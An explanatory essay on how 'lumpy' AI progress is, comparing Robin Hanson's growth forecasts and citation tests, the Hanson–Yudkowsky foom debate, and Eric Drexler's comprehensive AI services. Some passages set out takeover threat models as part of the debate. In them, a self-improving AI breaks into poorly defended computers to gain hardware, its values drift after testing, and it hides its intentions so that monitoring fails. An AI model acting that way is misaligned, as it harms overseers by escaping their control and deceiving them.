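# Lumpiness of AI progress in Robin Hanson's forecasts and Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services

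## What are the two views, and what does "lumpy" mean?

In forecasts about artificial intelligence, lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who often uses the term, expects AI to improve through many small innovations from many teams, so he doubts that any one project will get far ahead of the rest of the world. His best-known opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated him in 2008 and thinks that a single system could improve itself past everything else on Earth. Eric Drexler, an engineer first known for his proposals for nanotechnology, describes advanced AI in his 2019 report as a large and growing set of services, each with a bounded job.

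All three consider whether one AI system could come to dominate the world, and much safety work depends on the answer. Hanson has pointed out that designing one AI whose values never drift would protect the world only if there is one main AI. If there were many systems of similar ability, somebody would have to govern all of them, which he thinks would be very hard.

### The scenario in dispute

In the dramatic version of domination by one system, called "foom", an initially small AI system improves itself and suddenly rises in power. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, expects "a fast, local increase in capability", where "fast" means weeks or hours. The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around and would quickly produce technologies that humans would need decades to reach. Hanson gives an outsider's description of the same scenario in *Foom Update*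 (2022). A computer system starts out weak and under its sponsors' full control. It studies and rewrites itself, and within days or weeks it is more capable than all humans and all other computers combined. The rewriting also changes its values in ways that nobody predicted.

This view combines four claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true: the growth is quick, it happens in one place, it comes from the system's work on itself, and the system has goals that it acts on. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, few people still think an overnight jump is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. The discussion is now about growth over months.

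A local takeoff is rapid AI growth concentrated in one project, and a global takeoff is rapid AI growth across much of the world economy at once. The two could be equally fast. A local takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. A lead is the amount of time by which one project is ahead of the next. Leads shrink through leakage, the spread of a project's advances to its rivals through publication, copying, staff moves or trade. Foom therefore needs secrecy as well as speed, since competitors who learned a self-improving system's key trick within a week could use it too.

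Drexler's terms describe what AI systems are like rather than how fast or where they grow. An AGI agent is a single general AI system that plans and acts on its own goals ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence). An AI service is a task that some system performs for a user. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of translation, where the job ends once the system has turned the input text into output text. The system may need deep knowledge of history, psychology and geophysics to translate well, possibly more than any human has, but in Drexler's view it uses all that knowledge for the translation, and the job doesn't require plans about the future of the world. Services can also include systems that act in the world. A self-driving car senses, plans and steers, but Drexler counts it as a service because people build it for a bounded purpose and test it against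 that purpose.

Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is Drexler's name for a set of AI services that has grown to cover nearly everything, including the development of new services. Developing new services this way is a form of recursive improvement, in which AI technology helps to develop better AI technology. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Later writers mostly pictured one machine redesigning itself. Drexler keeps the idea of an explosion, so he does not forecast slow progress either, but he does not think it requires a single machine. The improvement could run through many separate tools, with one searching for better network designs, another testing them, and another designing chips, and no one system would contain the whole loop.

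### Hanson's forecast from economic growth

Hanson bases his expectations more on economic history than on how AI systems work. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) took estimates of world output assembled by the economic historian Brad DeLong and extended them with newer estimates of prehistoric population. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before, fit the resulting two million years of data well. The table gives the figures from his preferred version of the model, with speed-ups calculated from the doubling times.

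| Growth mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold (against the growth of animal brains) | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145-fold | more than 9.2 |

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is shorter than any the world economy has yet had, because Hanson's model treats the transition to industry as unfinished. The model combines an old economy of size x with a new one of size y by the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is plain addition. A larger a makes the transition sharper, as when a new way of life pushes out the old one, and an a near zero makes it slow, because the old and new economies help each other grow. The best fit for the arrival of farming is 2.4, a sharp change. For industry it is 0.094, which is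 so gradual that on this model the transition was only about half complete at the turn of the millennium. The observed doubling time of about fifteen years should therefore keep falling toward six as the transition continues.

If another mode follows and its speed-up resembles one of the past three, dividing 6.3 years by each of those speed-ups gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a remarkably precise estimate, but the precision depends heavily on the choice of curve. His simpler model, which adds exponentials together, fits the data nearly as well (an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7) and gives new doubling times that range from under three weeks to four years. Both models rely on a sample of three or four transitions, the oldest of which he reconstructs from genetics and fossil skulls.

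Hanson presented the argument to engineers in 2008, with rounder numbers, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Past transitions multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250, and output now doubles about every fifteen years, so he concluded that the next economy might double every week to every month. (Dividing fifteen years by 60 and 250 actually gives three weeks to three months, which is closer to the "every few months or faster" of his later statements.) He estimates the length of the transition from the same record, in which each switch took much less time than a single doubling under the old regime. The switch to farming took a few millennia, while hunters had doubled every quarter of a million years, and the switch to industry took a few centuries, while farmers had doubled every nine hundred years. By that rule the next switch should take less than fifteen years,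 and Hanson usually says about a decade. He is much less specific about the date. Hunting lasted nine doublings and farming seven, and industry had already lasted ten by 2008, which would make the next transition overdue. If industry instead lasts sixteen doublings, the figure for the growth of animal brains, the transition would come around 2075. Later he has said only that it is likely some time in the next few centuries.

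Hanson argues that AI could speed up the whole economy a hundredfold if machines could do most of what workers do. Human labor is the one input that matters nearly everywhere, and about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Improving a single sector could not have that effect, because farming, mining, energy and transport are each a few percent of a rich economy, and even a perfect manufacturing technology would touch less than a tenth of American output. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson gives three reasons why growth would accelerate once machines could replace most labor. Factories can turn out machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise human ones. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of a worker would start to fall at that rate too. And a bigger, faster-growing economy spends more on improving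 computers, which makes machine workers cheaper still. The machines would not need to be smarter than people, only roughly as good and cheap to copy.

Hanson is therefore forecasting fast change. An economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year, which is more extreme than almost anything in current debate. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about where the growth happens. As he reads the farming and industrial transitions, large parts of the world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly overtook the rest. The farming case fits this a little awkwardly, because by his own account only a few of some four million humans settled down at first, and the communities they founded came to make up most of the world's population. But that took thousands of years and a great many villages, none of which ruled the others for long.

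The world economy is growing more slowly than the trend Hanson extrapolates from. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) puts world growth at 3.0 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. At 3 percent, output doubles in about 23 years, whereas the fifteen-year doubling in Hanson's trend requires 4.7 percent. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) are very optimistic about what AI systems will be able to do, but still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4 or 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. At that rate, growth during an AI boom in the 2030s would be about as fast as the growth Hanson describes as normal. This doesn't refute Hanson, since his dates are loose enough to allow for 2080 or 2100, and Moll and Imas decline to argue about growth that far ahead.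 But the growth statistics show no sign of the transition yet. Hanson has since worried, in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, that falling birth rates may shrink the population, and with it the rate of innovation, for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives before the decline has gone far.

### Innovations, tasks and firms

Outside AI, "lumpy" is an ordinary business term. The wiki entry *Lumpiness* gives examples such as a company whose sales are lumpy because a few weeks bring in most of the orders, and a charity whose rent is a smooth expense but whose property tax is a lumpy one. The entry also rightly notes that there is no agreed threshold for how uneven something must be to count as lumpy. Lumpiness is best treated as a matter of degree, so claims about it need a comparison.

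They also need a noun. In this debate three different things can be lumpy.

Hanson usually uses "lumpiness" to mean innovation lumpiness, which is the extent to which progress in a field comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. For example, a household could halve its heating bill all at once by buying a new boiler, or gradually by sealing windows and insulating pipes over several winters. Buying the boiler is the lumpy way to do it. If AI progress is lumpy in this sense, the team that finds the big advance first may be far ahead almost immediately.

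Tasks can be lumpy even when no innovation is involved. A task is lumpy to the extent that one wide-ranging system must do it because splitting it up would be too inefficient. Picking an orchard is not very lumpy, since ten people can do it about ten times as fast as one. Writing a wedding speech is lumpier, since ten people who each write a tenth of it will spend longer agreeing on it than one person would have spent writing it. Drexler's picture of advanced AI assumes that most valuable work is more like picking an orchard, or that people can organize it that way. Foundation models make this less obvious than it was in 2019. A foundation model is one large trained model that is adapted to many tasks, and it is not clear from the definition whether its users are dealing with one big system or with many small services that run on the same model.

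Firms, or the projects that develop AI, are lumpy when a few of them own most of the capacity. Bread supply is lumpier in a town that buys all its bread from one supermarket than in a town that buys from six bakeries. Hanson introduced this kind of lumpiness to the discussion in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), his response to Drexler, where he compares the fear of one giant AI with the old fear that capitalism would end in a few giant companies. He also writes there that Drexler's argument is "somewhat similar" to his own, but is about tasks, whereas his was about innovations.

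Something can be lumpy in one of these three senses without being lumpy in the others. The supermarket is a large lump as a firm, but its work divides into hundreds of separate jobs, and it probably grew through thousands of small improvements in stocking and delivery. The wedding speech is a lumpy task, but millions of unconnected people perform it every year. A great invention may leave no firm dominant if everybody copies it within months. *Lumpiness* also suggests that many small insights might add almost nothing until the last one is found, just as a bridge is useless until its final plank is down, so ability could jump even though no single insight was large.

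Evidence that innovations are small is therefore not, by itself, evidence that tasks can be divided or that ownership will be spread out. Even if AI consists of narrow services, one owner could hold them all. Hanson's argument relies on innovations being small, and Drexler's on tasks being divisible. Is either enough to rule out one system gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and do both rest on the same reason?

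## Why did Hanson expect AI to come from many small innovations?

Hanson began by asking whether a small group had ever pulled far ahead of everybody else by improving its own tools. He raised the question in November 2008, in the blog posts that opened his debate with Yudkowsky and that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The first post is about an imaginary company and doesn't mention AI.

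### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Some tools help people improve other tools. If tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, then an improvement to any one of them eventually leads to further improvement in that same tool. Hanson calls an especially favorable run of this kind a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms die out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history were big and long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

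He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering a company called UberTool, which has found a promising set of tools that improve one another. UberTool plans to spend millions on these tools, keep the main improvements secret, and put all its effort into making its own toolmakers more productive. It will emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The potential profit is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify an investment, but Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the chance is even that big.

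In the UberTool scenario, a firm improves itself in secret and emerges suddenly, as an AI does in a foom. Anyone who finds the firm's plan absurd but the AI version likely therefore has to explain what AI adds. Yudkowsky first answered that the company would need something on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming set too low a standard.

Hanson's real-life candidate was Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking and working. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had seen early that computer tools would be unusually good at improving one another, knew in some detail what they would look like, and ran a skilled team on that plan for years. If such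 a head start could make a small team overwhelmingly powerful, Engelbart's team should have shown some sign of it. Instead he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson observes that the tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving them.

Hanson thinks most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as key ideas, and that these insights usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. He doesn't think Engelbart was short of a few key ideas, and he doubts that traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped him much. Someone who has seen a modern word processor still has to work out how it should recover a file after a crash, and what "undo" should do when two people are editing the same paragraph.

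This is only one case, and Engelbart didn't follow the UberTool plan very closely. He showed his work to the public, and as Hanson acknowledges, he never suggested that his team might take over the world. His project also ended in a fairly ordinary way, by losing its funding. The case does show that vision, skill and an early start were not enough for a team of human toolmakers. It is weaker evidence about an AI that improves itself, because then the toolmaker is also one of the tools.

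### Content against architecture

In AI, the few big ideas would presumably be about architecture (the overall design of a system), and the thousands of small ones would be content: facts, skills and special-purpose parts. The debaters used the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's work as a test case and drew opposite lessons from it.

Lenat's 1980s program EURISKO used rules of thumb such as "investigate extreme cases". It also had rules for inventing new rules, which it could apply to themselves. EURISKO designed fleets for the war game Traveller and became champion without having played a human before. Then it ran out of useful improvements, even though Lenat was pruning its rules by hand. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat thought it had too little knowledge. From 1984 he led the Cyc project, whose staff typed in common-sense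 knowledge piece by piece, in the hope that the system would eventually have enough knowledge to read and learn on its own.

Yudkowsky called Cyc a waste of Lenat's life, but Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, found Lenat's reasoning plausible. Lenat argued that people overrate architecture and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson reasoned that if architecture matters less than people think, a foom that starts from an architectural discovery is less likely.

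Hanson went further and predicted that serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, and that programs able to use Cyc would arrive well before programs able to use ordinary human writing. The prediction failed, because language models learned from large amounts of ordinary writing and Cyc remained little used. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it.

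Lenat's view that AI needs a great deal of knowledge has held up better than his plan to enter it by hand. Current models are useful in large part because they contain so much knowledge, but it came from a general learning method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. This also weakens the link between content and gradual progress, because an AI system could gain many small pieces of knowledge all at once if somebody found a method that could absorb them all.

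Hanson made this argument again in *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010), a parody in which geniuses discover a deep mathematical theory of cities. By one estimate, the land around New York was worth 5.5 trillion dollars in 2002, mostly because of how people had organized the place. Anyone who could organize another fifty-mile square the same way could make trillions, use the money to improve the theory, design a war machine with it, and enslave everybody else. Hanson writes that nobody worries about this because "what makes cities work well is mostly getting lots of details right". He thinks minds are similar, with so many interdependent parts that nobody ever knows enough to redesign one from scratch, so they improve best by small steps.

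The comparison fits mature software, which programmers are often afraid to change for this reason. It is weaker for AI systems that people train rather than assemble. An AI laboratory can run many small experiments before it commits to a large model, whereas a city planner can't build many small trial cities and keep the best one.

### The argument step by step

The posts add up to an argument that goes roughly like this:

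1. A system that can do most mental tasks needs a great many good parts, because the tasks differ so much from one another.
2. Those parts improve mostly through small, specific innovations. Discoveries that improve nearly everything at once are very rare.
3. Small innovations come from a large community and spread through it, so any single team makes only a tiny share of them.
4. A team that cuts itself off can keep its own innovations secret, but it gives up the money it could have earned by selling them.
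5. No small team can therefore improve much faster than the rest of the world for long, and a team that can't do that can't overtake the rest of the world.

Hanson accepts that large innovations happen but argues that they are rare. When a reader of the 2010 post brought up "limited fooms" due to architectural insights, he answered that a few innovations had been unusually lumpy while most progress had come from many small gains. Around the time of the UberTool posts, he listed "lumpy design" among the factors that separate the best competitor from the others. He bases his argument mainly on the record of innovation outside AI, including evidence he later drew from how often researchers cite one another's papers.

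Thousands of small innovations require a large community only if no single actor can produce that many. In Engelbart's time, people could take this for granted because all the innovators were human. Yudkowsky challenges this assumption in some way in most of his replies.

### Brains as a precedent

*Surprised by Brains* (2008) is Yudkowsky's dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and now see the first humans. The skeptic concedes that brains might design things 50 percent faster than natural selection does. The believer expects them to be a thousand times faster, which the skeptic finds ridiculous because animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like that. The skeptic also expects chimpanzees to keep up with humans, reasoning that they share 95 percent of their genes with humans and so should be 95 percent as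 good at trading ideas.

Hanson counts the arrival of humans among his own three great accelerations, so he doesn't quite believe that a long smooth record rules out a jump. The dialogue is a strong answer to people who do, but his objection was about leakage, meaning the spread of innovations beyond those who first have them. Useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees had no way to copy the key brain changes in early humans. People can copy each other's ideas through imitation and talk, which has limited how far ahead the first people to have a new idea could get. His key question was what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

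Yudkowsky replied that a human can't take an improved brain algorithm off the shelf and install it. That is a good reason to expect humans to fall behind AI systems in general. Hanson then asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach other AIs. Yudkowsky's remark about humans doesn't answer this, because a rival AI might be able to install the improved algorithm. Hanson later used the human precedent to support his own view. In 2014 he wrote that the parts of a human brain are not very different from those of other primates, and that humans won because theirs were just different enough for innovations to pass from person to person through culture, which would mean that the biggest jump on record came from sharing innovations.

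### Cascades and insights

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky describes several ways steady effort can produce sudden results. One is a cascade, a series of improvements in which each makes the next easier to reach. For example, farming allowed regular trade, trade created debts, and people needed writing to record the debts. Yudkowsky thinks something similar separated humans from chimpanzees, as one line of apes happened to start on a long series of improvements, none of them decisive. Another is an insight, a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. He expects programmers with real insights into intelligence to gain sudden advantages over those without them.

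Insights challenge Hanson's argument directly, since he thinks they are very rare and Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is a likely place to find one. But an insight can spread, as calculus did, and make problems easier for everyone who learns it, so it gives a lasting lead only to someone who can keep it private. Cascades are a harder problem for Hanson, because a cascade can consist entirely of small innovations, as he says progress does. A cascade is dangerous because all its steps happen in the same place.

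The same post describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called k. If k is below 1, each starting neutron leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. With k at 0.9994, that is about 1,700 neutrons, after which the reaction dies out. At 1.0006 it never dies out, and in Fermi's pile it doubled every two minutes. The reaction was not self-sustaining until the team added the fifty-seventh layer, which was much like the earlier ones.

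So small equal steps can add up to a sudden change, which is a fair point against anyone who infers a smooth future from small innovations. But a commenter addressed as Tyrrell complained that the story doesn't contradict anything Hanson had said. Tyrrell thought that Hanson, if anyone, resembled Fermi, because he claimed to have a model that gave a definite prediction. Another commenter disagreed, because Fermi had described a precise mechanism and Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events. The same commenter granted that Yudkowsky hadn't yet produced a model with numbers either. Yudkowsky admits in the post that the analogy is inexact, since a program has to find a new improvement each time it improves itself.

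### Recursion

Yudkowsky relied mostly on recursion, in which the system making the improvements is also the one being improved. Some of these loops level off, and his example is an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. If the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, and each gain in speed lets it find another gain a fifth as large, its speed rises to 1.2, 1.24, then 1.248 times the original and never passes 1.25. This is Fermi's formula again, with k at 0.2. EURISKO's loop was much richer than a compiler's, but its k was evidently also below 1.

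*Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) explains the idea with the example of a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. Over fifty years the friend collects $25,000. If he reinvested the interest on the same terms, the holding would grow to about $115,000. Spending the interest corresponds to dy/dt = m, where growth is constant, while reinvesting it corresponds to dy/dt = my, where growth depends on what has already accumulated.

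Hanson accepts that improvements compound, and his own growth forecasts already assume it. Yudkowsky argues that tools have improved for thousands of years while the brains that design them have stayed more or less the same. An AI that improves its own ability to do research would change the designer too, so he thinks past growth rates would be no guide. He gave the same answer to the Engelbart case. A mouse might make a computer scientist 10 percent more effective, but it can't design a better mouse. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, the outcome could have been different. Neither of them had a measurement, but Hanson thought 10 percent was far too low for modern office tools, and Yudkowsky replied that only the gains that go back into making better tools count.

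Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI will almost certainly either fizzle or explode, because growth at a pace humans could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. This doesn't follow from his equation, in which growth can double every fifteen years or every fifteen minutes, depending on m. A real explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise as the system improves, as in dy/dt = my^p when p is greater than 1. When p is less than 1, growth falls behind an exponential. Nobody in 2008 knew what p was for AI research, and Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't believe mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff. In his 2013 technical report on "intelligence explosion microeconomics", which closes the debate book, he tried to put the question in a form that evidence could answer. He asked how much additional intelligence a system gets back from the intelligence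 it invests in improving itself. Part of his evidence is that the brains of human ancestors kept growing for millions of years, which suggests that the returns to bigger brains did not fall off steeply.

All of this concerns how fast the loop runs, but Hanson mainly asked who would be inside it. Yudkowsky had two answers. One was that an AI could suddenly gain much more computing power. An AI running on a thousand processors might have a list of improvements that would take it fifty years to carry out. By breaking into poorly defended computers across the internet, it could get ten thousand times as much hardware. Even if that made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would also run on the bigger system. Hanson's argument doesn't cover this kind of theft, because it is about the supply of innovations and assumes that a secretive team will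 be short of resources.

His other answer was that a large community may be a poor substitute for a large mind. Four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human, and a thousand scientists who read one another's papers are not equivalent to one scientist who has read them all and can connect their contents directly. If that is right, a single project could produce Hanson's thousands of small insights using one big system or many copies of a smaller one. It would still have to progress faster than the rest of the world, and whether it did would depend on whether others had AI systems of about the same quality.

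### How Hanson restated the argument

Hanson has returned to this subject several times since then. In 2011 he compared a theory of intelligence to a grand theory of "betterness" that would let its discoverer get better at everything, including improving the theory. He meant that "intelligence" is a summary word for being good at many different mental tasks, so there may be nothing general for such a theory to explain.

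Hanson gave the most careful version of this argument in 2014, in response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If intelligence is the average of many abilities, and each depends on many separate modules, then a much better system overall needs better versions of thousands of modules. Everyone else is also trying to improve their software. Better software may well help people write still better software, but that feedback works nearly as well outside a project as inside it. Hanson also thinks that most new software ideas have to wait for cheap enough hardware, so the whole field would come within reach of the same improvements at about the same time. He suggests that expecting AI to arrive as a single invention is like hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" was coming, which someone might have pictured as an object a blacksmith could forge.

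Hanson added that he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another in his years as a researcher. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those years ended around 1994, well before the methods behind current AI were developed. He has consistently described the opposing scenario in similar terms. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage in which a small team with tiny resources applies "a big innovation in AI software architecture" and pulls ahead.

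In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson conceded that the new language models suggested that architecture substantially influences performance, though he saw no clear sign that its influence was greater than in earlier AI systems. He also noted that the best models were only a little better than the second and third best, and that they did basically no self-improvement. The remark about self-improvement described the models of early 2022 and is now out of date.

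Hanson made a larger concession in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, in a post included in *Our Future*, a collection of his essays compiled by Arjun Panickssery. He wrote that, in a sense, the rise of humans, farming and industry each probably came from a single underlying innovation. But he replied that these were the three biggest innovations in history, and that large parts of the relevant world grew together each time. His argument now rests largely on how innovations spread rather than on their size. This fits the rise of humans badly, since he had said in 2008 that the human innovation could spread only as humans themselves spread.

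Hanson has since shifted his focus to falling birth rates. According to his university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, their underlying cause is cultural drift.

### What a foom requires, according to Hanson

The 2023 post also takes the scenario apart into conditions that all have to hold:

- One small venture comes across a single, extremely powerful innovation.
- It keeps every other venture from using that innovation while its own system grows.
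- The system becomes far smarter than everything else, including other AI systems, in nearly all important areas.
- It can manage the enormous problem of coordinating its own parts at its new size.
- It is an agent and not a mere tool.

Two more conditions must hold for the result to be a catastrophe. The system's behavior, which seemed well aligned with its owners' wishes in thorough testing, must become almost unrelated to those wishes after the growth. The usual monitoring must also fail to detect or stop the change, either because everything happens too quickly or because the system hides its intentions. A few days later, Hanson added that a language model would also need to be very good at designing and testing new architectures before it could attempt such growth.

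A long list of conditions like this makes an outcome look improbable, which is correct if the conditions are independent. If five independent conditions each have a 30 percent chance, the chance of all five being met is about a quarter of one percent. But if the first has a 30 percent chance and each of the others has an 80 percent chance once the ones before it are met, the chance of all five is about 12 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and Hanson doesn't multiply probabilities himself. He bases his argument on how much the whole scenario differs from past experience.

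Several of his conditions clearly go together. A system far smarter than everything else in nearly all areas would probably be good at coordinating its own parts and hiding its intentions, because those are two of the areas. If it grew within weeks, rivals would have little time to copy the innovation and testers little time to notice a problem, so speed alone makes two of the conditions much easier to meet.

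Others depend more on what people do before any explosion starts. A company that sells access to its models, publishes papers and loses staff to competitors will struggle to keep a key innovation to itself, however powerful it later turns out to be. Developers also have some choice about whether to build an agent, although customers may well want one.

Yudkowsky would not accept the first item on the list. His cascade needs only a long run of ordinary innovations, not a single powerful one, as long as one system makes them faster than outsiders can copy them. Hanson's evidence that innovations leak to outsiders counts against that scenario, but his evidence that most innovations are small does not.

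## How lumpy is innovation outside AI?

Hanson bases his view of AI on a claim about innovation in general. In a 2018 blog post, he wrote that, according to a vast literature, "most of the value in innovation is found in many small innovations". He also proposed a test that could change his mind.

Hardly anyone disputes that most innovations are small, since there are thousands of minor improvements, such as slightly better door hinges, for every invention like the transistor. The claim that small innovations together are worth more than large ones is stronger, and whether it is true depends on how unequal innovations are in value.

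### Most innovations and most of the value

Researchers often describe such inequality with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Sizes follow this distribution when they are the product of many independent factors. The standard deviation of the logarithms (σ) alone determines how unequal the sizes are, and its square is the log-variance. The top tenth's share of the total is Φ(σ − 1.28), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve below x, and a tenth of the curve lies above 1.28. For the top hundredth, 2.33 replaces 1.28.

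| Spread | Innovations smaller than average | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% | Share of bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-variance 1.3 (σ = 1.14) | 72% | 12% | 44% | 13% |
| Log-variance 4 (σ = 2) | 84% | 37% | 76% | 2% |

Most innovations are small in both rows. The first row uses the curve that researchers have fitted to scientific citations, which Hanson suggested looking at. In that row, 56 percent of the value lies outside the top tenth of innovations, so Hanson's claim is true if "small" means anything below the top tenth. In the second row, the claim is false by a wide margin.

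### The citation test

Hanson treats the number of later papers that cite a paper as a rough measure of how big an advance it was. His proposal has three steps:

1. Divide each paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year.
2. Observe that in most fields the resulting scores follow roughly the same lognormal curve.
3. Check whether recent machine learning papers are much more unequal than that curve.

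If machine learning advances in unusually big lumps, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson expected to find no such concentration.

He took the second step from *Science of science*, a 2018 review in the journal *Science* by Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues, which described the rescaled curves as essentially indistinguishable across disciplines. The review adapted its chart from *Universality of citation distributions* by Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), which covered fourteen fields, mostly using papers from 1999. Raw citation counts differ greatly between these fields. The average paper had about 39 citations in developmental biology and fewer than 6 in aerospace engineering, so an aerospace paper with 20 citations did better for its field than a developmental biology paper with 100. When each paper's citations were divided by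 its field's average, one lognormal curve with a log-variance of 1.3 fitted all the fields reasonably well.

Computer science and cybernetics, the closest of the fourteen fields to AI, also came out at 1.3. But that figure is based on 704 journal articles from 1999, and machine learning researchers now publish mainly at conferences. The estimates for single fields ranged from 1.0 to 1.8, which would put the top tenth's share between 39 and 52 percent. Most of that variation was within the margin of error.

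A larger study found more variation. In *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) studied 184 fields and included uncited papers, which the earlier study left out. They found the score that a tenth of all papers exceeded, then calculated the share of each field's papers that exceeded it. If every field followed the same curve, that share would be close to 10 percent everywhere. It was 7 percent in crystallography and 14 percent in the science of paper and wood. The share was below 9 or above 11 percent in 55 fields, while chance alone would have produced about 13 such fields. Much of the difference came from uncited papers, and without them the number fell to 23 fields, against an expected 14.

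Radicchi and Castellano (2012), in *A Reverse Engineering Approach to the Suppression of Citation Biases*, replied with a larger study. They found that nearly all fields belong to one family of curves and that most differ only in their average. This is a weaker kind of universality, because two lognormals with log-variances of 1.3 and 4 also belong to one family. The lognormal is also only an approximation. Thelwall, in *Are the discretised lognormal and hooked power law distributions plausible*, found that it failed a strict test of fit in most of the cases he tried.

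So step two holds approximately, which is probably good enough for Hanson's purpose, since he was looking for a large departure. Step three has a practical problem, though. Hanson thought five years of machine learning papers would be enough, but Waltman and colleagues found that fields differ much more when citations have only three years to build up than when they have ten. An unusual result for recent papers could therefore come from the short time they have had to collect citations.

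### Machine learning papers

Nobody appears to have published this test for machine learning since Hanson proposed it more than eight years ago. Several similar studies mostly point to more inequality than he expected.

The nearest study, *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025), covers 60,406 papers from seven leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. It measures citation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper has nearly all of them. For each conference and year, the coefficient was usually between 0.6 and 0.8. That whole range is above Hanson's benchmark, a lognormal with log-variance 1.3, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.58. If citations followed a lognormal, the top tenth of papers would hold between 46 and 70 percent of them. At ICLR, one of the seven conferences, the mean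 was 230 citations per paper and the median was 35, a ratio of more than six, compared with about two for the benchmark.

Both comparisons use mismatched data. Ma and colleagues counted uncited papers, which raises the Gini coefficient, and the ICLR averages mix papers that have had ten years to collect citations with papers that have had one. Citations in computer science were also highly unequal before the current AI boom. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) put the Gini coefficient for the field's journal papers at 0.73 and found conference papers even more unequal.

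There is some evidence of a recent rise. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers and found that the Gini coefficient of citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, the year researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A lumpy field would look roughly like this. But they measured all citations made in each calendar year rather than how citations divide among papers of the same age, so older classics may account for part of the rise. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, have data on 106,622 conference papers that would suit Hanson's test fairly well, but they compare parts of AI with one another, not with other sciences.

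On this evidence, machine learning is probably somewhat more unequal than the typical field. It is unclear whether the difference is large enough to change Hanson's mind, partly because he never said how large it would have to be.

### Rank and size

A few days after publishing the post, Hanson added the caveat that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the best paper of the year in one field is a thousand times as important as the typical paper, and in another field only ten times. If researchers in both fields cite the best work available, the two papers could end up with the same citation score. Citation curves would then look alike across fields even if some sciences were far lumpier than others. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted to see clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields before he accepted it.

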